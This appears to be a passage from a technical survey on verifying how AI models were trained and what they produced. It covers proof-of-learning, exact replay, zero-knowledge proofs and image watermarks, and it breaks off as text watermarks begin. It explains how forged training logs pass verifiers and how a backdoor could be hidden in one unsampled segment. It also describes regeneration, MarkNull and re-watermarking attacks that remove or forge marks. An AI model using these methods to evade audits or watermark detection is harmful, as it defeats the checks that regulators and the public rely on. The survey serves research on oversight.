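The first is reproducibility, which requires that a verifier with the logged data and settings can repeat any honest step to within a known small error. For each step, there is provably a smallest tolerance that would accept a chosen share of honest repeats. Finding it requires knowing how the noise behaves at that step, which depends on the machine, the software and the stage of training. Nobody has a good enough model of this noise. At some steps, the smallest tolerance that accepts honest trainers may also admit too many forgeries, in which case no value of the tolerance δ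 works.

Representativeness is the assumption that the log contains a smaller set of steps such that, if any step in the log is invalid, at least one step in the set is invalid too. Checking that set gives a verifier the same assurance as checking every step. Choosing steps by size doesn't guarantee such a set, because the size of one step carries no information about whether the others are genuine. How to choose better is an open problem.

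The third assumption is that nobody can use the final weights to produce a *valid* log, one in which every step is real training, with less computation than honest training is expected to take. The straight-line attack doesn't violate this assumption, because its steps are not real training. Fang and colleagues looked for attacks that would. They tested whether a training step on each image in the training set would bring the forger's model closer to the stolen one. None did, either from a fresh start or after 200 epochs of training. When they made up data to steer the training, fitting the data mostly conflicted with approaching the stolen weights. A modified optimiser moved the model steadily closer, but the model was still far from the stolen weights after as much computation as honest training.

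Forging a log has so far taken less computation than training, but this has been tested only a handful of times and has not been proved. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, training to the end always produces the same weights. A deep network's loss has many low points and many routes to each, and nobody knows whether having the weights at one of them reduces the computation needed to find a valid route there. Fang and colleagues concluded that a formal proof of the protocol's robustness is not currently possible.

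They did find a better acceptance rule. Let g be the logged movement between two checkpoints and g′ the movement that the verifier gets when it repeats the steps. Instead of a fixed tolerance, the verifier accepts when

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a movement and α is a constant, which they set to 1. On the straight line, g is about 0.0013 long and g′ is almost zero. The allowed error is then almost zero too, while the actual error is about 0.0013, so the log fails. With α at 1, the rule also forces the two movements to point within 60 degrees of each other, because the shortest side of a triangle lies opposite an angle of less than 60 degrees. To check for false alarms, they trained a model honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and it passed in all five runs.

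Fang and colleagues wrote that the rule thwarts all the attacks known at the time, but their published results cover only the two that exploit the tolerance (the straight line and Zhang and colleagues' second attack). The rule doesn't stop large genuine steps from drawing the check away from the other steps, because the large ones pass honestly. Fang and colleagues also tested the rule only against attacks that predate it, and the history of image detectors suggests that such tests deserve little weight. They listed as an open question whether an adversary could get around even the best possible tolerance.

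### Seeds, incentives and timestamps

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, also blamed the tolerance. They replaced it with random seeds that the protocol assigns to the trainer, so that the verifier can repeat the steps almost exactly, and had the verifier choose at random which stages to check. They likened the problem with checking only the most suspicious steps to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, because cheaters can design logs around any fixed criterion for suspicion. Their protocol aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat, with heavier expected penalties for worse cheating. That makes sense for people who do computing work for payment, but it is less reassuring when a developer's reason to lie has nothing to do with the cost of computation.

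Timestamps have a similar limit. They settle a dispute over a stolen model because the owner's log is dated earlier than one the thief forges later. They don't help when a developer reports on its own model, because there is no earlier log to compare against.

People still build on the original idea. *SciCheck* (2026) adapts the spot checks to help scientists verify each other's training runs, and acknowledges that adversaries can forge logs that pass with less work than training takes. *PoLO* (2025) finds the same weakness in newer ownership schemes that log and replay training, and proposes a chain of watermarks in the model instead.

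### Judging a log by the data it implies

Repeating the training steps also requires the trainer to share its data, which may be private. In 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed a variant in which the verifier sees only the checkpoints and tests six statistical properties of the path they trace. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues broke it with a small change to a known attack. The forger starts from the stolen weights and trains backwards on partly mislabelled data, with an extra term in the loss that pulls the model towards the random initial weights. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, five of the six properties were the same for the honest and the forged log. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, should be smaller for honest training, but it was 0.021 for the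 honest log and 0.019 for the forged one.

This is a single experiment, and its assumptions differ from those of Liu and colleagues. They had assumed that the forger had at most about a tenth of the data and didn't know the starting weights, and that the trainer saved a checkpoint every epoch. Chang and colleagues gave the forger all the data and the random seed, and saved a checkpoint every five epochs. Full access to the data is a fair assumption when the data are public, but it is harder to see how a thief would get the seed.

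They then looked for a general difference between honest and forged logs, rather than studying one attack at a time. They concluded that the path of an honest run depends more on the data than a forged path does, and proved a version of this for forgers who manipulate the training algorithm. In the proof, they measured dependence as the mutual information between data and path, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

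Nobody can measure mutual information directly for paths with so many dimensions, so the verifier creates a small set of synthetic images and adjusts them until training on them reproduces stretches of the logged path. It then trains new models on these images and measures their accuracy on real test data. If the log is genuine, the images should contain some information about the real data, and the new models should do fairly well. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose log gives the highest accuracy.

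Chang and colleagues tested this against four kinds of forgery, including the straight-line attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as the accuracy from the honest log divided by the accuracy from the most successful forgery. A ratio below 1 means the verifier accepts the thief's claim over the honest trainer's.

| Network | 10 synthetic images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
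| Small three-layer network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-34 | Did not converge | 0.94 | 1.09 |

The honest trainer won every time with 500 images but lost to the thief every time with 100 or fewer. The margins were mostly wider on CIFAR-100 and reached 1.41 for ResNet-34 with 1,000 images. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that the method will suit large commercial models. They haven't tested it on language models, and they acknowledge that it has no strict security proof.

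The forgery most like honest training was usually the hardest to detect. In it, the forger trains normally but adds a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen model. Weakening that pull makes the log look more honest, but the log then takes more work to produce. In four of the six combinations of network and dataset, the version with the weaker pull came closer to fooling the verifier. All four forgeries adapted attacks on earlier schemes, and none was designed to make the synthetic images look good.

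The guarantee also depends on the threat model, which excludes any forger willing to use as much compute as the honest trainer. The model assumes that any training method using less compute than the honest one must steer towards the stolen weights regardless of the data. It also assumes that nobody can find data that produce a chosen update using less compute than the training step itself. Zhang and colleagues attempted roughly this in their first attack, and since neither they nor Fang and colleagues could make it work, the assumption is plausible. But accepting it means taking for granted much of what Fang and colleagues had found nobody could prove.

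The bigger difficulty for oversight is that the method compares rival logs, while a regulator examining one developer's account of its own training has only one. Chang and colleagues don't give a minimum accuracy that a single log would have to reach.

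## Checking training by exact replay or cryptographic proof

The straight-line forgery passed because the proof-of-learning verifier had to accept small differences between its own result and the logged one. A verifier that could repeat a training step and get exactly the same bits would need no tolerance. The starting checkpoint, data and settings would determine a single correct next checkpoint, and a point on a line between two models would almost certainly not match it. A forger could still pass with steps of real training, but would have to compute every step that the verifier might repeat.

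### Why the same sum gives different bits

Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Language models mostly do matrix multiplication, in which every entry is a long sum, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among many parallel units. The order of addition depends partly on the chip and partly on the software, which picks a routine according to the shape of the matrices. That shape changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely next word, and produced 80 different outputs.

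*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that little of this variation is random. Unmodified inference software gave identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size were the same. A100 cards from two cloud companies also gave identical bits. The exception was a routine, found only in some models compressed to integers, that adds partial sums from parallel units in whatever order the units finish.

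Cankaya then wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how the GPU rounds at each step. For the feed-forward blocks of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, it matched every intermediate value on four types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For an attention block reading 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it matched all 71 million values compared. A verifier therefore doesn't need the same chips, provided the company records its configuration. Most of the configuration stays fixed, and recording the batch size adds one whole number per forward pass.

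These experiments covered inference only. Training also computes gradients, and some standard routines for computing them do add numbers in the order they arrive. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer them, but they can slow training. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, rising with the length of the training texts. When individual layers were split across GPUs, the deterministic settings they tried cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, though they expect a custom routine to recover the loss.

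Exact replay also lets several parties run the same training and compare results. In *Verde* (2025), a referee settles any disagreement by finding out which party computed wrongly. This works if at least one party is honest, but a regulator will rarely have a second company willing to repeat a frontier training run.

### Committing first, then drawing at random

Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as training, so the verifier has to sample. The trainer first hashes every segment of the run, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. The trainer publishes this hash, called the Merkle root, before anyone draws segments at random. For each drawn segment, the trainer hands over the checkpoints and the few hashes that connect them to the root. Any later change to a segment would produce a different root.

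If m of n segments are false and the verifier draws k of them, then

chance of drawing a false one = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≥ 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 segments, 100 of them false, 29 draws find a false one 95.5% of the time. The simpler expression on the right gives 95.3%, and it depends only on the share of false segments. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks would catch a company misreporting 0.1% of its inference records with a probability of about 96%, however many records there are.

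Sampling is much worse at finding a single false segment, where the chance is k/n, or 2.9% in the example. A trainer could do harm with just one, by using it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, which tested the framework for scientists who verify each other's training, the chance of catching such a segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

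The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails if the verifier draws it. *SciCheck* drew 10 segments each from runs of small networks in which the trainer had skipped some steps. When 30% of a run was fabricated, 2% to 4% of the runs passed, close to the 3% the formula predicts. But one run with 10% fabricated passed even though the verifier had drawn a bad segment, which exact replay would have caught. The first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, so its error was 0.58, within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

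*SciCheck* also provides a rare direct comparison between the spot-check and a learned verifier. The verifier, a neural network trained on gradient statistics from an honest run, looked for anomalies in the statistics that the trainer submitted. It detected mislabelled training data well, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on two of the three kinds of network. When the trainer filled in skipped steps with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, neither this detector nor two simpler ones exceeded 0.56. The spot-check exposed the same forgeries by recomputing the segments. However, the networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and the experiments did not include forgeries designed to survive recomputation.

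The timing of the draws matters as much as their number. *SciCheck* proposes committing and drawing one epoch at a time, which saves storage, with a fixed total of k draws. A trainer who sees the draws as they happen will know when all k have appeared and can then fabricate the rest of the run without risk. The proposed repair is to decide independently for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. The protocol as described also lets a trainer commit genuine segments from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that each segment starts where the last one ended and that the final one ends at the submitted model. Neither repair depends on predicting how a trainer will forge a run.

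In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the overhead of replay enough to run it during training. Their system adds a fingerprint of the weights to a signed chain after every update and replays 1% of the updates, which added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model. They compared it with proof-of-training-data, a statistical method from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023). That method relies on a model briefly fitting recent examples unusually well, which leaves traces in its checkpoints of which data it saw and roughly when. Liu and Sharma found that the method rarely detected undeclared data that the trainer had added, because the declared data leave their traces whether or not other data are added.

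*Training Witnesses* also has a weak point, because the program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate, extract or modify it. This relies on the code being hard to reverse-engineer, which is a much less secure assumption than the hardness assumptions behind a digital signature.

### Schemes that keep a tolerance

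Some designers keep an empirical tolerance because they want to check work done on whatever hardware is available. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the same training on ten types of GPU, measured how far the gradients differed, and set the limit at three times the measured differences. The verifier replays randomly chosen stretches of training and compares the whole distribution of gradient differences with this limit, so a large change to a few gradients isn't averaged away. The customer fixes the full recipe, including the learning rate, before training starts. This rules out the near-zero learning rate that the straight-line forgery needed.

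None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including an adaptive one designed to alter chosen predictions while keeping its changes within the limit. The same attack got past proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third method in at least one setting each. But they claim to catch only "gradient-visible" deviations, those that exceed the limit, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state. Their evidence that nothing harmful fits within the limit comes from one family of attacks. They ran those attacks themselves, and many designers of image defences that were later broken had also tested their own work.

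*DiFR* checks inference within a tolerance. The company and the verifier share the random seed that picks each token, and the verifier runs the company's text through a trusted copy of the model to see whether it picks the same tokens. Over 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, a score measures how strongly the trusted copy preferred a different token, and honest runs determine the threshold. This detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. In one model, a slight increase in the randomness of sampling was harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because those runs differed more from the trusted copy. Widening the tolerance to cover more configurations makes cheating harder to detect.

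Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies use different hardware and software. Cankaya instead proposes recording the configuration and removing the tolerance. Which approach is more realistic probably depends on who is checking, since a regulator may be able to demand those records but a customer of an online service usually can't.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of training establishes

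A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined a version for training. The trainer publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the dataset and the model without revealing them, and then proves that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model.

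To build such a proof, the trainer writes the computation as a very large set of equations, and the verifier tests them with random challenges. A classic example is Freivalds' algorithm, which checks whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C almost always fails.

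Forging a cryptographic proof is infeasible in the same sense as forging a digital signature. The verifier doesn't need a calibrated threshold or examples of past attacks.

Rounding is a problem here too. In floating-point arithmetic, computing A(Br) and Cr adds numbers in different orders, which gives different rounding errors, so Freivalds' test rejects honest results. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, but the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore limits its guarantee to training that followed the rules "under quantization/approximation tolerances".

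### What proofs cost

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. The proof must account for every intermediate value, and it uses numbers up to 256 bits wide on chips built for 8 or 16. Checking the finished proof takes seconds at most. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judged in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every backward pass (the gradient computation) of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

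Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers could verify frontier training at an overhead of 2% to 10%. For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would be $2–10 million, mostly for making the arithmetic deterministic. The proofs would cost about $326,000.

These figures are compatible with Xia and colleagues' because the proposal proves only selected parts of the run. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate values at every step, and devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps or single operations to challenge. The developer re-runs them and proves that the results fit the published roots. Of the challenges suggested for a 100,000-step run, only ten cover a full step, and each of those takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

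Even a full-step proof cryptographically verifies only a sample of each matrix's entries, so its coverage of the run is statistical. With 4,605 entries sampled per matrix, the chance of missing a deviation is about 10⁻²⁰ if it affects 1% of the entries, 1% if it affects 0.1%, and 63% if it affects 0.01%. The other records might still reveal such a small deviation, but nobody has worked out how small a deviation could be and still be useful to an adversary.

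Most of these figures are also estimates. The slowdown is based on measurements from a model about 58 times smaller, and the proving speed is an assumption. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone, list thirteen open problems, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept will take 36 months. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only part of the network), both of which are common at the frontier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for checks between rival states, makes re-execution in sealed-off facilities its first choice and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, "if and when they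 mature".

### A true statement about the wrong thing

Proofs that took less computation would still establish only the statement someone chose to prove. *zkLLMPoT*, presented as a proof of training, proves only what score a finished model gets on test texts. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Proving the operations covered so far takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. The proof doesn't show which data or how much computation went into the model.

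Liang and colleagues suggest using the same method for membership inference, with the developer proving the model's loss on a chosen document. The proof establishes the loss, but inferring membership from a low loss is as unreliable as in the simple loss test that Carlini and colleagues ran.

A proof that covers the training itself ties the model to a committed dataset, but it doesn't show that the dataset is free of poisoned examples or that the company trained no other model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues added the network recorders because a developer who makes all the commitments could otherwise invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

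A certified audit doesn't automatically carry over to deployment. The certificate from *zkLLMPoT* applies to a whole-number copy of the committed weights, run on the auditor's texts, and the company may serve something else. Karvonen and colleagues describe tests of outside companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched the reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time. A perfect proof about the reference weights would not have detected this difference. Users would need a further check that ties each answer to the audited weights, and the auditor's texts would have to resemble what people ask.

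## Image watermarks read by trained decoders

Replay and proofs check how a company trained a model, while an image watermark checks what the model produced. The watermark has to work even after people have cropped, compressed and reposted the picture. A digital signature over the exact pixels would stop matching as soon as a phone re-saved the file. The watermark's designers therefore have to decide which changes its detector should tolerate.

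### Teaching two networks to hide and read a mark

Google's SynthID-Image had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, described its design. It uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with small changes, and the decoder takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Google trains them together. Let f be the encoder, g the decoder, x an image and τ a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as a crop. Training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

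ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here ℓ is the loss for a wrong verdict, d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. Nobody draws the pattern by hand. Training finds changes that people can't see and that the decoder can still read after the alterations. A larger ε makes the mark sturdier and easier to see. The mark can also carry a message, for instance about which model made the picture.

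Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked images when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The next best system detected 90.6% and 83.4%. Robustness to one kind of alteration doesn't ensure robustness to others. StegaStamp, an older research watermark, was detected in every marked image with added noise but in only about 25% of those with spatial changes such as rotations.

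The false-alarm rate of a keyed text watermark can come from a calculation. That doesn't work for a trained decoder, because the bits it reads from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coin flips. Google instead compares a picture's score with the scores of n unmarked calibration images:

p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Flagging a picture only when p is at most 0.001 limits false alarms to 0.1% and requires at least 999 calibration images. This guarantee applies to pictures that resemble the calibration set, but not to a picture that somebody has altered to raise its score.

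### Accidents and opponents

The training formula averages over alterations, but an opponent needs only one that works. Gowal and colleagues also give a version that uses the worst possible alteration instead of the average, and describe the training it requires as largely unsolved. The "most severe" setting in their tests is much weaker than this, because it means a strong crop or heavy compression from a fixed list. They did not search for a change that exploits the decoder.

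In Google's threat model, an attacker mainly wants to remove a mark or forge one. Stealing the networks or the secret keys would help with both. Google's defences include training the decoder on some adversarial changes and making the mark depend on the picture, so that an attacker can't copy it from one image to another. The mark also varies between similar pictures, which makes it hard to predict. If a new attack appears, Google can retrain the decoder, but it can't change the marks already in circulation.

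Google doesn't claim that these measures would stop a determined attacker who has the decoder's weights. It says it aims to make attacks from outside too expensive to carry out at scale. It also tested SynthID against what Gowal and colleagues call "weak" regeneration, so the results may not apply to stronger regeneration attacks.

### Redrawing the picture

Regeneration uses a generative model to redraw the picture. The model has learned what pictures look like, so it reproduces the face, the street and the lighting, and has no reason to reproduce a faint pattern that the picture doesn't need. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, put this in a general form:

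redrawn image = A(φ(marked image) + random noise of spread σ)

The function φ turns the image into another representation, often a compressed one, and A is a generator or denoiser that reconstructs an image from the noisy representation. The noise makes the watermark unreadable, and A repairs the damage to the image.

They proved that this works against any mark that changes the pixels by at most a distance Δ, including marks that nobody has invented yet. If L is the factor by which φ stretches or shrinks the change, then every possible detector has

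miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With σ equal to LΔ and 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 9.2% of the redrawn images. Doubling the noise lowers that to 3.4%.

The noisy representation is a random draw around one of two points, depending on whether the image carried the mark, and the points are at most LΔ apart. A detector has to work out from a single draw which point was the centre. When the noise is as wide as the gap between the points, the detector usually can't, and a secret key doesn't help. The generator receives only the noisy version, so it can't restore what the noise has destroyed.

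A second theorem bounds the loss of quality. Suppose the generator can restore a noisy *unmarked* picture to within some distance of the original, and fails with probability δ. Then it can bring the marked picture to within the same distance of the unmarked original, and fails with probability at most e^((LΔ/σ)²) · √δ. With σ equal to LΔ, a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most 0.27%. The theorem assumes a good enough generator exists, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of available generators, which has improved a great deal since 2023.

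Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI images. Redrawing removed over 99% of the marks made by three of them. Only a diffusion model with a lot of added noise removed the fourth, StegaStamp. A diffusion model makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. StegaStamp also alters images far more than the other three and blurs them noticeably. The theorem predicts that such a mark is harder to remove, since a larger Δ needs a larger σ, and more noise lowers the quality of the attacker's image.

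### Marks in the content

The proof has little force when Δ is large. Tree-Ring, a research watermark, hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the mark influences what the picture shows. The marked picture has no unmarked twin that differs by a few faint pixels. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, and a redraw that keeps the content also keeps much of what the detector needs. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted their attacks, and recommended that research move towards marks of this kind. (A more general impossibility theorem covers them too, but needs other assumptions.)

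A company can apply such marks only while generating the picture, and detecting them can be slow because it involves running the generation process backwards. Google chose to mark finished pictures instead, partly because one encoder then works for all its current and future generators.

Tree-Ring resists redrawing, but it also doesn't withstand every change that leaves the content alone. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that moving the picture slightly sideways was enough to disrupt a variant of Tree-Ring.

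### The removal challenge

That result came from a public contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. In the "beige-box" track, teams knew the watermarking methods but not their settings. In the black-box track, they knew neither. Each track had 300 marked images, and the score combined image quality with the share of marks still detectable at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The top five teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the images on average.

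Shamshad and colleagues won both tracks. After their attacks, the detectors still found 3.7% of the marks in the beige-box track and 4.3% in the black-box track, or about 11 and 13 images out of 300. Knowing the watermarking method apparently made little difference, though the comparison is loose because the two tracks used different images. Part of the reason is that the marks left traces, such as artifacts along the borders, or rings and squares in the frequency spectrum. The team sorted the images of unknown origin by these traces and adjusted its redrawing to each group. The contest was easier for attackers than Zhao and colleagues' set-up in one respect, because teams could check their scores up to five times a day.

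### Attacks from 2026

By 2026 researchers had shifted their aim to attacks that work on every kind of mark and damage the picture less. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets marks in the starting noise. It uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise that a picture came from, then changes the picture's compressed representation until it no longer correlates with that noise. The researchers tested nine watermarks on 100 images each. For four of these watermarks, the table shows the share of message bits that the decoder still read correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Tree-Ring carries no message, so its row gives the share of images detected at a 1% false alarm rate. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

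| Watermark | Where the mark enters | Redrawn by a VAE | Redrawn by a diffusion model | MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | Finished image | 64.8% | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| Stable Signature | Weights of the generator | 62.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | 98.6% | 99.7% | 41.6% |
| Tree-Ring (images detected) | Starting noise | 83% | 78% | 43% |

The two watermarks placed in the starting noise mostly survived the older attacks that redraw the image, as Zhao and colleagues would have expected, but MarkNull damaged both. Another recent attack removed Tree-Ring from every image, though its images had by far the worst quality of the methods compared.

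Cao and colleagues summarise MarkNull's effect as an average bit accuracy of 53.14% over the eight marks that carry messages. This average makes the decoders' results look closer to guessing than they were, because scores below 50% cancel out scores above it. The average distance from 50% was about 7 points. For one mark, VINE, 64.9% of the bits were still read correctly. Zhao and colleagues required only 59 correct bits out of 96, or 61%, to declare a mark present, so a decoder might still detect VINE if its message is about 96 bits long. The public model and the image generators were all versions of Stable Diffusion, so attacks on the starting noise may transfer less well to a generator with a different design.

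They also tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, using the Gemini app to check for the watermark. Redrawing the images with a VAE removed none of the watermarks, but each of the other eight attacks, including MarkNull and the older diffusion redraw, removed all 20. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. The Gemini app is also unreliable, since it gave The Intercept contradictory answers. But it recognised all 20 images after the VAE redraw, so it was probably working when it found no watermark after the other attacks. Gowal and colleagues mention having tested and hardened SynthID against attacks like the VAE redraw.

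*Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes a watermark by redrawing only part of the image, because redrawing all of it changes many pixels that have nothing to do with the mark. One network predicts which pixels matter most to the mark, and a second, trained only on clean images, redraws them. The attack needs neither access to the detector nor knowledge of the watermarking scheme. Chen and colleagues report that it removed marks more reliably than earlier attacks and did less damage to the image.

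The simplest of the 2026 attacks is to add another watermark. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) noticed that embedding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same task, since both require finding a small, invisible change that moves a detector's score. Anyone who can run a published encoder therefore has a removal tool. The researchers tested six watermarking schemes as attacks against eight schemes on two image collections, for a total of 96 combinations. Applying the same scheme a second time cut detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal to nearly zero, with less than half the visual damage of the strongest older attacks tested. No added watermark pushed the detection rate of ZoDiac or RoSteALS below 50%. SynthID was not among the eight schemes attacked.

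The attacker has to know which scheme made the first mark to choose the right second one. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the scheme from the image alone, and it was right 88% to 95% of the time. Together with the visible traces in the NeurIPS images, this suggests that keeping the scheme secret gives little protection.

### Forged marks

Re-watermarking also leaves a new mark that reads as valid. When the two schemes differed, the decoder recovered the attacker's message perfectly, so whoever marks an image last can claim to own it. This forgery is limited because the message is the attacker's own. While a company's encoder stays private, it is harder for an attacker to put that company's mark on a genuine photograph and make people dismiss it as AI-made. If a company publishes its encoder or decoder, Gowal and colleagues expect removal to become particularly easy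 and forgery to become the greater concern.

As a safeguard against forged watermarks, Google has explored storing a fingerprint of each picture it generates. The fingerprint is a short numerical summary that changes little when somebody edits the picture. A watermark would count only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint, so a forger would need a photograph resembling something Google's AI had made. False matches become more common as the collection grows, so Google would have to delete old fingerprints.

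A genuine mark can mislead people as well. PhoneArena's *Latest change to Gemini app by Google allows you to show others* notes that Gemini also puts SynthID on users' own photographs when they edit them in the app. The mark then correctly indicates editing, but it is not evidence that the event shown never happened.

### What defenders can still rely on

Most people who post AI images probably never try to remove the watermark, so the relevant detection rates for them are those after everyday alterations, which are excellent. A platform can therefore use SynthID to label most AI images. It is much less useful to election officials and courts, who will mostly care about images from people with a reason to hide the images' origin.

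Ordinary viewers now depend more on the invisible mark. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) reported in August that users can turn off the visible mark on Gemini's images, videos and music, while the invisible one, SynthID, stays. Users can't do this in countries where the law requires visible marks, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI Generated Media* (2026). Attackers gain little, since software could already erase visible marks, but people who don't check a picture for SynthID may no longer see any sign that AI made it.

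Defenders can also restrict access to the detector or limit the number of queries, which can slow attackers who need many. Only trusted testers could use Google's verification service when Gowal and colleagues wrote, but Google has since opened its detector to everyone. Restricting access would have done little against regeneration, MarkNull or Hide&Seek, because none of them queries the detector.

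Cao and colleagues tried to detect whether a watermark had been removed. Their check redraws a suspect picture with a diffusion model and flags the picture if the result differs too much. It caught over 90% of attacked images for one watermark with few false alarms, but for others the scores of attacked and untouched images overlapped. The check is another learned detector, and they tested it only against attacks not designed to evade it.

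The other layer of defence is signed metadata. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin. As with any digital signature, publishing the verification software doesn't help a forger. Сизов (2026) reported in *Google тепер дозволить користувачам видаляти видимі водяні знаки* that Google has released Credentio, a library that lets developers build the check into their own programs.

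Software often strips metadata by accident, and anyone can delete it on purpose. A missing C2PA record is therefore evidence of almost nothing, although a valid one is good evidence of who signed the file. If the record is gone, the watermark may still identify the picture, unless someone has removed the watermark too.

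## Text watermarks and the argument that strong marks are impossible

Text loses signed metadata even more easily than pictures do, because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind. A mark that survives copying has to be in the words themselves. Readers can see any change of wording, unlike small changes to a picture, so text watermarks use the many places where a language model could have continued in several equally good ways.

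### Counting green tokens

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary, converting the scores into probabilities and drawing a token at random according to them. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes how KGW, the best-known watermark, changes this process. For each new token, KGW feeds the previous token and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The output splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model adds a small bonus to the green scores before it draws. The bonus has little effect where only one token fits, but where several would fit, green tokens appear more often than their share of the vocabulary would predict.

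The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the split at every position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

where L is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the surplus over what chance would give, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

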